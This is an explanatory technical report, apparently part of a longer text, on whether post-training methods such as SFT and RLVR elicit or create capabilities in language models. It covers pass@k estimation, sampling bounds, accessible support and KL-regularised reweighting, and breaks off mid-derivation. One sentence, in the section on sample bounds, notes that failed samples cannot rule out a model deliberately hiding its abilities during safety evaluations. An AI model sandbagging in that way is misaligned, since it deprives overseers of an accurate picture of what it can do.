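# Capability Elicitation and Capability Creation in Language Model Post-Training

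## What post-training does and why its gains are hard to interpret

Post-training is any further training of a language model after its large-scale pretraining on text. It turns a program that continues documents into one that answers questions, writes code and works through mathematics, and it often raises test scores by a wide margin. Researchers disagree about whether higher scores mean that the model has learned something new. Suppose a model solves a certain mathematics problem once in a thousand attempts before post-training and nine times in ten afterwards. Someone who tests it once before and once after will conclude that it gained the ability to solve the problem, while someone who tests it several thousand times will conclude that it always had the ability but rarely succeeded.

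A gain from post-training is capability elicitation if training only made the model more reliable at something it could already do, and capability creation if training enabled it to do something it could not do before. A test score rarely shows which of these happened. Knowing how a model produces an answer and what the common training methods train it on helps explain why.

### From base model to post-trained model

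A base model is the model before the post-training step under study. It usually comes straight from pretraining, in which it is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). *Lecture 1* of Nathan Lambert's course on post-training gives the usual amount of text as 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, randomly draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same question can therefore get a different answer each time.

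The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small changes across many tokens can change it greatly. If a solution takes a hundred independent steps and one slip ruins the result, a model that completes it once in a thousand attempts gets each step right about 93.3% of the time, while a model that completes it nine times in ten gets each step right about 99.9% of the time. Real models can notice and repair mistakes, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how a modest gain in reliability at each step can look like a new skill.

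A base model often lacks only the habit of answering questions. Lambert prompts Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, with the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model correctly names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, also names Bush, but it does so in a full sentence, adds that he served two terms, and stops.

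Developers can get from the first kind of output to the second in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect prompts paired with example answers and adjust the model to raise the probability of each answer, token by token. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the example answer.

Preference optimisation trains on comparisons. A human or machine annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the classic version, developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of high-scoring answers while a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses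 no separate reward model and trains directly on the chosen and rejected answers.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned score with a verifier, an automatic check that accepts or rejects an answer. The verifier may compare the final answer to a math problem with a key, or run a set of tests on code. The model trains on its own attempts, so some of them must succeed from the start. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a batch of 16 contains an accepted answer only about 1.6% of the time, and the other batches have no success to reinforce.

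In distillation, a strong model generates answers and a smaller model is trained on them, as Lambert (2026) illustrates in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The loss can be identical to the SFT loss, with text from a different source.

Most finished models have gone through several of these procedures. According to Lambert's lecture, OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used roughly 10,000 instruction examples, 100,000 preference comparisons and 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, two years later, used about a million instruction examples, a million comparisons and 10,000 RLVR prompts. The final model's score therefore cannot show which stage produced the gain. The "base model" in an RLVR experiment may also already be fine-tuned.

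### One attempt and many

The standard metric for performance over multiple attempts is pass@k, the share of problems on which the verifier accepts at least one of k sampled answers. Pass@1 is the ordinary single-attempt success rate. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In the opening example, the base model has a pass@1 of 0.1%. Its chance of at least one success is 9.5% with a hundred attempts, 63% with a thousand, and above 99% with five thousand. The trained model starts at 90% and reaches 99% with two attempts, so the gap of nearly 90 percentage points at one attempt almost disappears at five thousand. If the base model's true rate were zero, its curve would stay at zero for every k. But pass@1 rounded to the nearest percent would show 0% before training and 90% after in both cases.

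Benchmark averages hide a similar difference. Of two models with a pass@1 of 10%, one may have a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while the other always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. The first model's pass@50 is above 99%, while the second's is still 10%. Training could therefore make the first model reliable on many more problems.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) warns that when k is large enough, a model will produce correct answers by accident if the range of possible answers is small. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest that researchers often use as a benchmark, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing succeeds once in a thousand tries, the same rate as the base model in the opening example. Qu recommends reading a random sample of the successful answers, checking whether the reasoning is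 valid, and reporting the rate of false successes. Without such a check, a rare success is weak evidence that the model could already solve the problem.

### Imitation and discovery

A popular shortcut skips this counting and infers the answer from the training method. On this view, a model trained with SFT imitates examples and can at best match them, while a model trained with reinforcement learning (RL) tries things, receives rewards, and can discover solutions nobody showed it.

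In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei writes that a model should learn from its own attempts rather than mimic people's successes, because its strengths differ from those of humans. He considers imitation useful at the start, to lift the success rate above zero. He treats it as well accepted that RL trains models to solve mathematical word problems better than SFT on human-written reasoning does.

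*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) compared SFT and RL on tasks that included visual navigation, and tested the models under conditions that differed from training. The RL-trained models carried their performance over, while the SFT-trained models appeared to have memorised the training rules. The experiment is good evidence about transfer, which is separate from creation because a model can transfer a skill it had before training. The RL runs also started from a model already trained with SFT, which the researchers found necessary to stabilise the output format.

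Yuhao Li and Shengchao Liu, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, object to the slogan itself in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), a position paper without experiments. They point out that the supervised loss raises the probability of whatever text the developer supplies, regardless of its source. The text may come from human experts, a search program, a stronger model, or the model's own attempts after a verifier has removed the failures.

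In the opening example, a developer could sample ten thousand answers from the base model, keep the ten or so that the verifier accepts, and fine-tune on those. The loss is pure imitation, but the model generated every answer it is trained to imitate. Such procedures are common. Lambert's lecture describes them as rejection sampling, usually with a reward model judging the answers, and lists Llama 2 and DeepSeek R1 among the models whose training included this step. Another developer could apply the same loss to solutions from a much stronger model, which might use a method that the base model had never produced in any number of attempts. Both fine-tuned models might succeed nine times in ten, but there is reason to suspect that training added a new capability only in the second case.

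The other half of the slogan is no more accurate. Many RL procedures penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Li and Liu argue that under a strong penalty, training mostly reweights answers the base model already gives, making the rewarded ones more frequent in proportion to their earlier probability. They accept that RL can help create capabilities, but they attribute the creation to whatever brought new candidate answers within reach, such as search, tools or interaction with an environment, and say the reward selects among those candidates.

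Separating RL's objective from its supply of candidate answers matters for experiments, because a study that compares SFT on a few weak demonstrations with RL using a verifier and thousands of samples varies both at once. The distinction may matter less in practice, since checking an answer often takes much less work than writing a good one, and RL may reach solutions that no human has demonstrated whichever component gets the credit. Li and Liu prefer a comparison that gives SFT the same selected samples. Similarly, for models that handle both images and text, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that SFT on a stronger model's answers can match or even surpass RL in certain settings, and tries to narrow the remaining gap by filtering the training data. We therefore can't infer from a method's name whether a training run created a capability or only elicited it, though none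 of this shows that any particular RL run only elicited one.

### The elicitation view

The suspicion that post-training adds little of its own is older than the current interest in RLVR. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named it the "superficial alignment hypothesis" in *LIMA*. They proposed that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (their word for the later stages) teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts and answers, three quarters of them from community forums and other websites, without reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other models on 300 test prompts. They judged its response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with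 DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also beat a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

These results support the claim about format. The test prompts asked for things like advice and travel plans, and the judges chose the response they preferred, so the study has little bearing on hard problems with checkable answers. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes a related criticism, that this line of work shows light methods achieve alignment to a certain degree but does not validate the hypothesis or measure how far it holds. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, attribute much of the later dispute to the lack of precise definitions of "knowledge" and "capabilities". Critics took the hypothesis to imply that performance should level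 off after very little fine-tuning, found tasks on which it kept rising, and concluded that the hypothesis was incomplete.

Lambert was one of those critics, although he shares the intuition that the potential lies in the base model. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, written when Claude 3.7 was Anthropic's latest model, he argues that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviours already in the base model. He compares this to Formula 1, where a team starts the season with a new car, then makes large gains in aerodynamics and systems while keeping the same chassis and engine. His own example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score on the team's post-training evaluations rose from 35 to 48 between two versions, with most of the pretraining unchanged.

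Lambert rejects the word "superficial" because the changes go well beyond style. He writes that a few thousand examples can shift a model's manner and raise its scores on chat benchmarks, but that these gains do not always carry over to harder tasks. RL on mathematics problems can lead a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests. He thinks the potential was already in the base model and that drawing it out took substantial work.

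The opposing view is that post-training teaches specific skills. Its supporters could cite OpenMathInstruct 2, a dataset that researchers used to improve mathematical performance by fine-tuning on up to 14.3 million examples. Lambert answers that most of the gain came early in that training, and that RL on a few thousand prompts can improve performance far more. He infers that so little data could hardly have taught the model mathematics from scratch. The inference is plausible but indirect, because it relies on how much data the training needed, not on whether the base model could already produce the same solutions. Lambert grants that developers can teach new skills and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, but he thinks it is often safer to assume that the skill appeared in the pretraining data. That assumption is a sensible default for a developer deciding where to spend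 effort, but using it as evidence is circular, because anyone who starts from it will count nearly every gain as elicitation.

The argument from small data has also become harder to make as RL runs have grown. In his more recent lecture, Lambert describes the training of Olmo 3.1, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Its RL run took about 28 days on 224 processors, and the model was still improving when the team had to stop. Lambert asks whether RL at this scale draws out more of the base model's existing abilities or teaches new ones, and leaves the question open.

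Li and Liu try to make that question answerable by replacing talk of latent knowledge with accessible support, roughly the set of behaviours that a model can produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. They classify a gain as elicitation if it falls inside that set and as creation if it enlarges the set. The answer in the opening example then depends on how many attempts the base model may have, which the description left out. The empirical questions are whether a boundary that moves with the budget can still separate two kinds of learning, and on which side of it the gains from reinforcement learning, search, tools and stronger teachers fall.

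## Accessible support: what a model can produce within a budget

The support of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. For a language model, this set contains almost everything. The network computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every token has some probability at every step, and so does every finite string of tokens. Even a tiny, badly trained model has a correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in its support, as long as the proof fits within the maximum length. Support is therefore too broad to define a model's capabilities, because under that definition no training method could ever create a new one.

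Some sampling rules give certain tokens a probability of exactly zero. Nucleus sampling, for example, keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up a set share of the probability, such as 95%, and discards the rest. But a developer can change that share without changing the model, so these zeros are a poor guide to what the model has learned.

Li and Liu instead propose accessible support, which covers only what a model can practically produce within finite budgets. What counts as accessible depends on the base model, how answers are generated, the signal used to judge them, and the budget.

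How answers are generated can greatly affect what a model produces within a budget. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, and measured how its success varied with temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of sampling. For a version with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 with one attempt per problem and 0.8 with a hundred. A researcher who drew a hundred samples at 0.2 would therefore underestimate what the model could solve in that many attempts.

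The judging signal can also mislead. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on puzzles that included prime factorisation. The base model tended to write "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" where the verifier expected only the right-hand side. The RLVR model, which had been trained on this family of puzzles, usually followed the format. The researchers clarified the prompts and cleaned up the answers before scoring them. Otherwise, the verifier would have rejected correct factorisations, and better formatting could have been mistaken for a new arithmetic skill.

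Li and Liu mention sampling, decoding, search, optimisation and divergence (how far the model may move from its starting point) as parts of the budget. Including optimisation is awkward because, if the budget allows as much training as the run under study, everything the run achieved was already accessible, and creation is impossible by definition. Researchers therefore have to set a budget for the base model without further training, usually a number of samples and a maximum length for each. They disagree about whether that budget should also include search.

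Li and Liu present accessible support as a diagnostic concept and do not claim that it has a unique estimator, so two careful researchers could apply it to the same model and disagree. It is still more definite than the earlier definition from Chen and colleagues. In an appendix, they called a model capable of a task if prompting, light fine-tuning or another technique could get the model to perform it by harnessing latent capabilities "rather than adding new capabilities". That definition assumes we can already tell latent capabilities from added ones.

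### Counting questions, strings or strategies

Wu and colleagues make accessible support precise by counting questions. For a question x, let s(x) be the probability that one response, sampled under stated settings, passes the verifier. All correct responses contribute to s(x), however they are worded. A question is accessible if s(x) > ε, where ε is a chosen threshold above zero.

Nobody can observe s(x) directly, so the researchers also define an observed set, the questions with at least one accepted response among n samples. As with pass@k, a question enters the observed set with probability 1 − (1 − s(x))^n if the samples are independent. The accessible set depends only on the model and the settings, while the observed set also depends on which samples happen to be drawn.

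Comparing the observed sets before and after training gives four counts:

- preserved questions, which both models solve at least once;
- gained questions, which only the trained model solves;
- lost questions, which only the base model solves;
- never-solved questions, which neither model solves.

These counts show changes that an average hides. In one comparison on 50 language questions, the base model (itself distilled from a stronger one) and its RLVR-trained successor each solved 12. Both solved ten of the same questions, so training gained two and lost two, leaving the score at 24%. Wu and colleagues also compute a retention rate, the share of questions solved by the base model that were preserved, which here is 10/12. Their discovery rate, the share of questions solved by the trained model that were gained, is 2/12.

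Small gains and losses need careful interpretation, because two runs of the same model would also produce some. If a model solves a question in 0.1% of samples and a researcher draws 256 samples twice, there is about a 17.5% chance that the model solves it only in the second run, which looks like a gain, and the same chance that it solves it only in the first, which looks like a loss. Running the base model twice and counting these apparent changes would show how many gains and losses to expect from noise alone.

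Counting individual answers instead would not work because each one is far too rare, even though answers are what a model produces. One base model in the study wrote about 10,400 tokens per response on average, and its measured uncertainty corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.64 per token. A typical response therefore has a probability of very roughly 10^−2,000. Any usable threshold would exclude every long answer the model writes, including its answers to questions it always gets right.

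For the same reason, exact matching makes almost any training appear to create new capabilities. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) examined agents that look up information before answering. 83.9% of the RL-trained agent's search sequences, and 97.7% of the SFT-trained agent's, matched none that the base model had produced on the same problem. The paper nevertheless interprets the RL result as reweighting the base model's existing strategies.

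*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty while still working with whole responses. It compares the model with a reference distribution of good responses. For each response drawn from the reference, it divides the response's probability under the reference by its probability under the model. The coverage profile at N is the share of responses for which this ratio is at least N, and a lower share is better. A response with probability 10^−2,000 under the reference and 10^−2,002 under the model has a ratio of only 100, even though both probabilities are extremely small.

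They prove that good coverage in this sense is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which a developer draws N responses and keeps the best one. In an experiment on graph problems, coverage also predicted success over many attempts better than a standard measure of the average distance between the two distributions. But researchers generally cannot compute coverage because they don't know the probabilities that the reference assigns. Distillation is an exception if the teacher's probabilities are available.

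Strategies are closest to what people usually mean by a capability. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared a 14-billion-parameter base model with an RL-trained version on 240 questions, drawing 16 responses per question from each. A language model summarised the strategy behind each response and grouped similar strategies into "reasoning routes". The RL-trained model used fewer distinct routes, but some of them did not appear in the base model's 16 responses to the same question.

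Grouping responses by solution route could reveal a change of method that a count of solved questions would miss, but the result depends on how finely the routes are divided. A coarse grouping might treat all algebraic solutions as one route, while a fine one might treat each choice of substitution as a new route. Sixteen responses are also so few that they can easily miss a route the base model does use. If it uses a route 10% of the time, that route will be missing from all 16 responses about 18.5% of the time.

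Counting the questions a model can solve is the most practical way to measure accessible support, because a verifier can check whether each one is solved and the sampling error is easy to calculate. But the count doesn't change when the model finds a better method for a question it could already solve.

### What a sample can show

The table gives the chance of seeing at least one success for three true success rates. The last column gives the highest success rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence if no sample succeeds.

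| Samples per question | True rate 1% | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.01% | Upper bound after no successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.9% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 17.1% |
| 256 | 92.4% | 22.6% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 4,096 | over 99.9% | 98.3% | 33.6% | 0.073% |
| 8,192 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 55.9% | 0.037% |

If a model answers a question correctly in one of every thousand samples on average, the question will usually seem impossible for it after 256 samples, but 4,096 samples will almost always include a correct answer. The difference in sample count alone could cause most of the disagreement between two studies of the same model.

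The bound in the last column comes from solving (1 − u)^n = 0.05 for u, which gives u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or close to 3/n for large n. By the same rule, a researcher needs about 3,000 samples per question to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success when the true success rate is 0.1%. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, that means 1.5 million responses. Wu and colleagues measured 5,700 tokens per response for their smallest base model on this set, so the test would require about 8.5 billion tokens. Thresholds much below 0.1% quickly take too much compute to check.

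A model that never succeeds in a limited number of samples may still be able to succeed. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) used mazes to test a model that handles images and text. On longer mazes, the base model had no successes with up to 512 samples, which the paper calls a "hard zero". The paper concludes that valid paths are effectively absent and that no improvement in sampling efficiency could recover them. But 512 failures on one maze only bound the model's success rate on that maze below about 0.6%. If the true rate were one in 2,000, the model would still fail all 512 attempts 77% of the time.

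Failures on many mazes are stronger evidence, because they make it unlikely that the model had even a modest success rate on several of them. But a researcher still cannot tell from these failures whether the success rate is one in a million or zero. The bound also applies only to the prompt and settings that the researcher used. It does not rule out that the model is deliberately hiding what it can do, which matters for safety evaluations.

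A single success is weak evidence as well. One accepted answer in 4,096 attempts is compatible with a true success rate as low as one in 80,000, so it does not establish that the rate is above 0.1% or even 0.01%. The success may also be false. If a verifier wrongly accepts one response in 10,000, 8,192 samples will contain at least one false success about 56% of the time. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that rare false acceptances can affect their observed sets at large budgets. Reading the accepted responses, as Qu recommends, matters most for questions with only one or two successes.

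### Estimating pass@k from a finite sample

Researchers usually generate n responses to each question, count the c correct ones, and then want to know the chance of success with some smaller number of attempts k. The obvious method is to estimate the success rate as c/n and insert it into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues, in the Codex study, show that this gives results that are too low on average. They use

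pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k responses that contain no correct answer. Averaging the result over all questions gives the benchmark score.

Suppose that a model produces ten responses to a question and two are correct. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 56 of those groups contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%. Using the observed 20% success rate for five independent attempts instead gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 67.2%.

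A smaller case shows where the error comes from. Suppose a question has a true success rate of 50%, so its true pass@2 is 75%, and we draw two responses. Both methods give 0 if both responses fail and 1 if both succeed, each of which happens a quarter of the time. The other half of the time, exactly one response succeeds. The obvious method then gives 1 − 0.5^2 = 0.75, as if the failed response could be drawn twice, while the correct estimator gives 1, because the only possible pair includes the success. The obvious method therefore averages 62.5%, and the correct one averages 75%.

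The correction can be large when successes are rare. With one success in 200 responses, the estimator gives a pass@100 of 50%, while the obvious method gives 39%. Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k.

An estimate that is right on average can still be imprecise. When k equals n, the estimator returns 1 for a question if any response succeeded and 0 otherwise. Pass@k estimates are therefore least certain at the largest values of k, where claims about accessible support are usually made. The estimator also cannot estimate pass@k for k greater than n.

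### Four regimes

Li and Liu divide behaviours into four regimes by how hard they are for the base model to reach. The boundaries are informal, but each regime suggests a different explanation for a gain.

Stable behaviours already appear under ordinary sampling, and training mainly makes them more consistent. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the base model solved 98% of the easier prime factorisation problems on the first attempt, and the trained model solved all of them. Li and Liu also count much of instruction following and format control as stable behaviour.

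Tail behaviours are rare in a single attempt but appear under repeated sampling. On a set of dice problems, the base model solved none of the problems on the first attempt, 48% within 1,024 attempts and all of them within 8,192. The trained model solved 18% on the first attempt and all of them within 32.

Behaviours behind a barrier need a chain of steps that ordinary sampling seldom completes. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the term "Multiplicative Barrier" for the way success falls exponentially as reasoning chains get longer. If a task has 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right half the time, a complete attempt succeeds about once in a million, and 8,192 attempts have a less than 1% chance of including a solution. But if a program could check each step and save the correct ones, the model would need about two tries per step, or 40 in all.

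If only complete attempts are counted, a barrier is just a very thin tail. Pass@k doesn't distinguish a task with 20 checkable steps from one that needs a single one-in-a-million guess, although the two need very different remedies. Li and Liu argue that crossing a barrier requires changing how the model generates its attempts, through search, feedback on intermediate steps, tools or interaction. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* suggests another route, which is to make the individual steps more reliable by training on problems the model can already solve. Li and Liu's account of barriers gives this route too little weight. If each of the 20 steps became 90% reliable, complete attempts would succeed 12% of the time without any search.

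A behaviour is unsupported when the model can't learn it from either the examples or its own attempts. For example, a task might require a secret key of 20 random letters and digits. There are about 7 × 10^35 possible keys, counting capitals separately, and nothing in the pretraining data favours the right one. The model would never earn a reward by guessing, so someone has to give it the key or a tool that can look it up.

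Li and Liu describe this regime as the limit in which the base model gives a behaviour zero probability. Taken literally, that would leave the category empty under ordinary softmax sampling, which, as their argument implies, gives every behaviour a nonzero probability. Their looser description, behaviours that are unreachable with the current model, budget and training process, works better. Under that description, a large enough budget would turn an unsupported behaviour into a tail behaviour.

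### Random typing and moving thresholds

If the budget is enormous, a program's accessible support can include the proof of a theorem even though nobody would say the program can prove it. Suppose a program types letters and spaces at random, and a theorem has a proof exactly 100 characters long. With 27 keys, the program produces that proof about once in 10^143 attempts. Given 10^144 attempts, it would almost certainly succeed, so the proof would belong to its accessible support.

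Here the verifier supplies all the information in the proof. Picking one string out of 10^143 takes about 475 bits, whereas picking out a success that occurs once in a thousand attempts takes about ten. As the budget grows, more of the credit for a correct answer belongs to whatever selected it. Limiting the budget to what researchers could run avoids this problem for long answers, because random typing would never produce one within that budget.

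The lucky guesses that Qu warns about are harder to rule out when answers are short. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) studied a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 samples, the base model got every problem right at least once. A program choosing uniformly at random among the 30 values would have a 95% chance of finding the right one within 89 attempts.

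One proposed measure, Cover@τ, is the share of questions on which a model's success rate is at least τ. It makes the threshold explicit, and researchers can plot it for every value of τ. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, and as k grows, the weight shifts towards thresholds near zero. The average threshold under this weighting is 1/(k + 1), so pass@1,024 mostly reflects success rates around 0.1%.

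The choice of threshold can reverse a comparison. On a harder version of the probability problems, when many samples were drawn, the base model (which had already gone through instruction tuning) did much better than the RLVR-trained models. Its advantage was at very low thresholds. It still did well at thresholds below 1%, but its coverage had dropped sharply by the time the threshold reached 2.5%.

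Dragoi and colleagues take this as a less optimistic view of the base model's reasoning. That is fair where guessing is easy, but setting τ at 20% also excludes every genuine solution that the model finds once in a hundred attempts. Those are the solutions that distinguish elicitation from creation. A better threshold would be just above the success rate of guessing. For 30 equally likely answers, that means above 3.3%, while for a formal proof the threshold can be as low as the budget allows.

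A researcher can also change the threshold unintentionally, for example by testing the base model with 256 samples and the trained model with 4,096. Even if training had no effect on a question with a 0.1% success rate, the trained model alone would solve it 76% of the time, so it would appear to be gained. Wu and colleagues avoid this by using the same number of samples, the same settings and the same verifier for both models, which comparisons across papers rarely do.

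Even with a fixed threshold, the definition classifies some improvements oddly. If the threshold is 0.1%, raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.05% to 0.15% counts as creation because the question enters the accessible set, while raising it from 0.11% to 90% counts as elicitation. Yet the smaller improvement might come from making every correct answer three times as likely, without adding any new kind of answer. Wu and colleagues prove that reweighting alone can move a question across a fixed threshold in this way. Li and Liu treat reweighting as the mark of elicitation and a change in accessible support as the mark of creation, so their criteria conflict in such cases.

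The conflict arises only for questions near the threshold. If a base model succeeds on 5% of attempts, or on fewer than one in a billion, the classification is the same for any practical budget. Between those extremes, the label "creation" is not very informative without the success rates before and after training and the range of thresholds over which it holds.

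## Reweighting: how rewards and demonstrations shift probability

A developer may want a model to earn more reward without moving far from the base model. The distribution that best balances these two goals is found by multiplying the base model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. Li and Liu build their account of elicitation on this formula. It explains how a rare behaviour can become the usual one, but not how training finds that behaviour.

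### The trade-off between reward and distance

The usual measure of how far training has moved a model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given question, let p₀(y) be the base model's probability of answer y and q(y) the trained model's. Then

KL(q ‖ p₀) = Σ q(y) ln(q(y) / p₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. This is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely training made them. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It becomes infinite if the trained model gives any probability to an answer that had none before.

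In the report's opening example, training raises a success rate from 0.1% to 90%. The smallest divergence that allows this change is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.001) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.999), or about 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

KL-regularised RL maximises the average reward minus a charge for divergence:

J(q) = Σ q(y) R(y) − β KL(q ‖ p₀).

Here R(y) is the reward and β, a positive number chosen by the developer, is the penalty per nat. If a correct answer has a reward of 1 and β is 0.5, the change in the opening example adds 0.9 in reward but incurs a penalty of about 2.9, so it isn't worth making. At β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.59, so the change is worth making.

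To find the best q, we maximise J while requiring the probabilities to sum to one. A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces that requirement. Setting the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero gives

R(y) − β [ln(q(y) / p₀(y)) + 1] − λ = 0,

and rearranging gives

ln(q(y) / p₀(y)) = R(y)/β − 1 − λ/β.

Only R(y) differs from one answer to another on the right-hand side. Exponentiating therefore gives p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) times a constant, and the constant must make the total equal one:

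q*(y) = p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β).

Li and Liu derive the optimum this way. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a shorter proof, which rewrites the objective as

J(q) = β ln Z − β KL(q ‖ q*).

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the divergence in the second is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the unique optimum.

Only differences in reward matter. For two answers a and b,

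ln(q*(a) / q*(b)) = ln(p₀(a) / p₀(b)) + (R(a) − R(b))/β.

If two correct answers earn the same reward, their relative frequency stays the same. A base model that solves a problem by algebra nine times as often as by geometry would keep that ratio at the optimum, although it would solve the problem far more often.

### How a rare behaviour becomes common

Suppose the base model shows some behaviour with probability 0.001, and the verifier gives it a reward of 1 and everything else 0. The optimal probability is

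0.001 e^(1/β) / (0.999 + 0.001 e^(1/β)).

At β = 0.5, the exponential factor is about 7.4 and the behaviour's probability reaches only 0.7%. At β = 0.2, the factor is 148 and the probability reaches 13%. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the probability reaches 96%. The table gives results for other starting probabilities.

| Base probability | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
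| 10% | 45% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 13% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| One in a million | 0.0007% | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| One in a billion | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% | 0.002% | 33% |

Li and Liu use this pattern to explain sudden gains. A rare behaviour overtakes a common one when its reward advantage, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of how many times less likely it was at the start. In the example, that happens when β falls below about 0.145.

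This accounts for a large difference between the start and end of a run, or between two runs with different penalties. It does not explain a jump between two checkpoints of the same run if β stays constant. Such a jump can come from the way probability grows during training. Suppose that each update raises the odds of success by 20%. The success rate takes about 26 updates to climb from 0.1% to 10%, then about 24 more to reach 90%. It rises by about 10 percentage points in the first half of the run and 80 in the second, even though every update multiplies the odds by the same factor.

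A benchmark average will jump this way only if many questions start with similar success rates. If the rates are spread over several orders of magnitude, the model masters different questions at different times and the average rises gradually. Learning a new method that is useful for many questions could also produce a jump, so we can't tell from the shape of the curve whether training elicited a capability or created one.

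### Free energy and Bayesian updating

In physics, a system held at a fixed temperature settles into the distribution that minimises its free energy, F = E − TS, where E is average energy, T is temperature and S is entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. Low temperatures favour low-energy states, and high temperatures favour spread. Li and Liu treat reward as negative energy, so that maximising J is the same as minimising

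F(q) = Σ q(y) E(y) + β KL(q ‖ p₀).

The divergence takes the place of negative entropy, but it penalizes distance from the base model instead of distance from the uniform distribution. The solution, p₀(y) exp(−E(y)/β) / Z, has the form of a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probabilities of a physical system's states.

β plays the part of temperature here. A high β leaves the base model almost unchanged, and a low β concentrates probability on the answers with the highest reward. Li and Liu make this comparison themselves, but one line of their paper calls β the inverse of temperature. The slip is understandable because physicists often use the letter β for inverse temperature, and then write the exponent as −βE. The β in KL-regularised RL is also separate from the sampling temperature, which a developer can change after training is over.

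*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) had already interpreted the same formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, exp(R/β) is the strength of the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. In the example with β = 0.1, the prior odds are 1 to 999, the evidence multiplies them by about 22,000, and the posterior odds are 22 to 1. Li and Liu cite this work, and their contribution is to use the formula to judge claims about capabilities.

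Korbak and colleagues explain why RLHF needs a KL penalty. Without one, the best possible model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse. Better exploration wouldn't prevent it, and neither would a reward that captured human preferences perfectly, because putting any probability on a second-best answer reduces the expected reward.

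A verifier can give many answers the same top reward. A model that always gives one correct proof then gets the same reward as a model that varies among a thousand, so the unpenalised objective doesn't determine how probability is divided among them. A very small positive β does determine it, and as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the base model's distribution restricted to accepted answers. A developer can get this limiting distribution without training by sampling from the base model and discarding whatever the verifier rejects. Korbak and colleagues describe this kind of filtering as another way to approximate a Bayesian target.

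They also separate choosing a target distribution from trying to reach it, since either can fail while the other succeeds. The formula for q* describes only the target. They acknowledge that the Bayesian account doesn't yet explain some observations about training, such as the 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

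### Demonstrations as an energy

SFT has no reward, so Li and Liu work backwards. They ask which energy would make the distribution of demonstrations, p_demo, the optimum. The answer is

E_SFT(y) = −β ln(p_demo(y) / p₀(y)).

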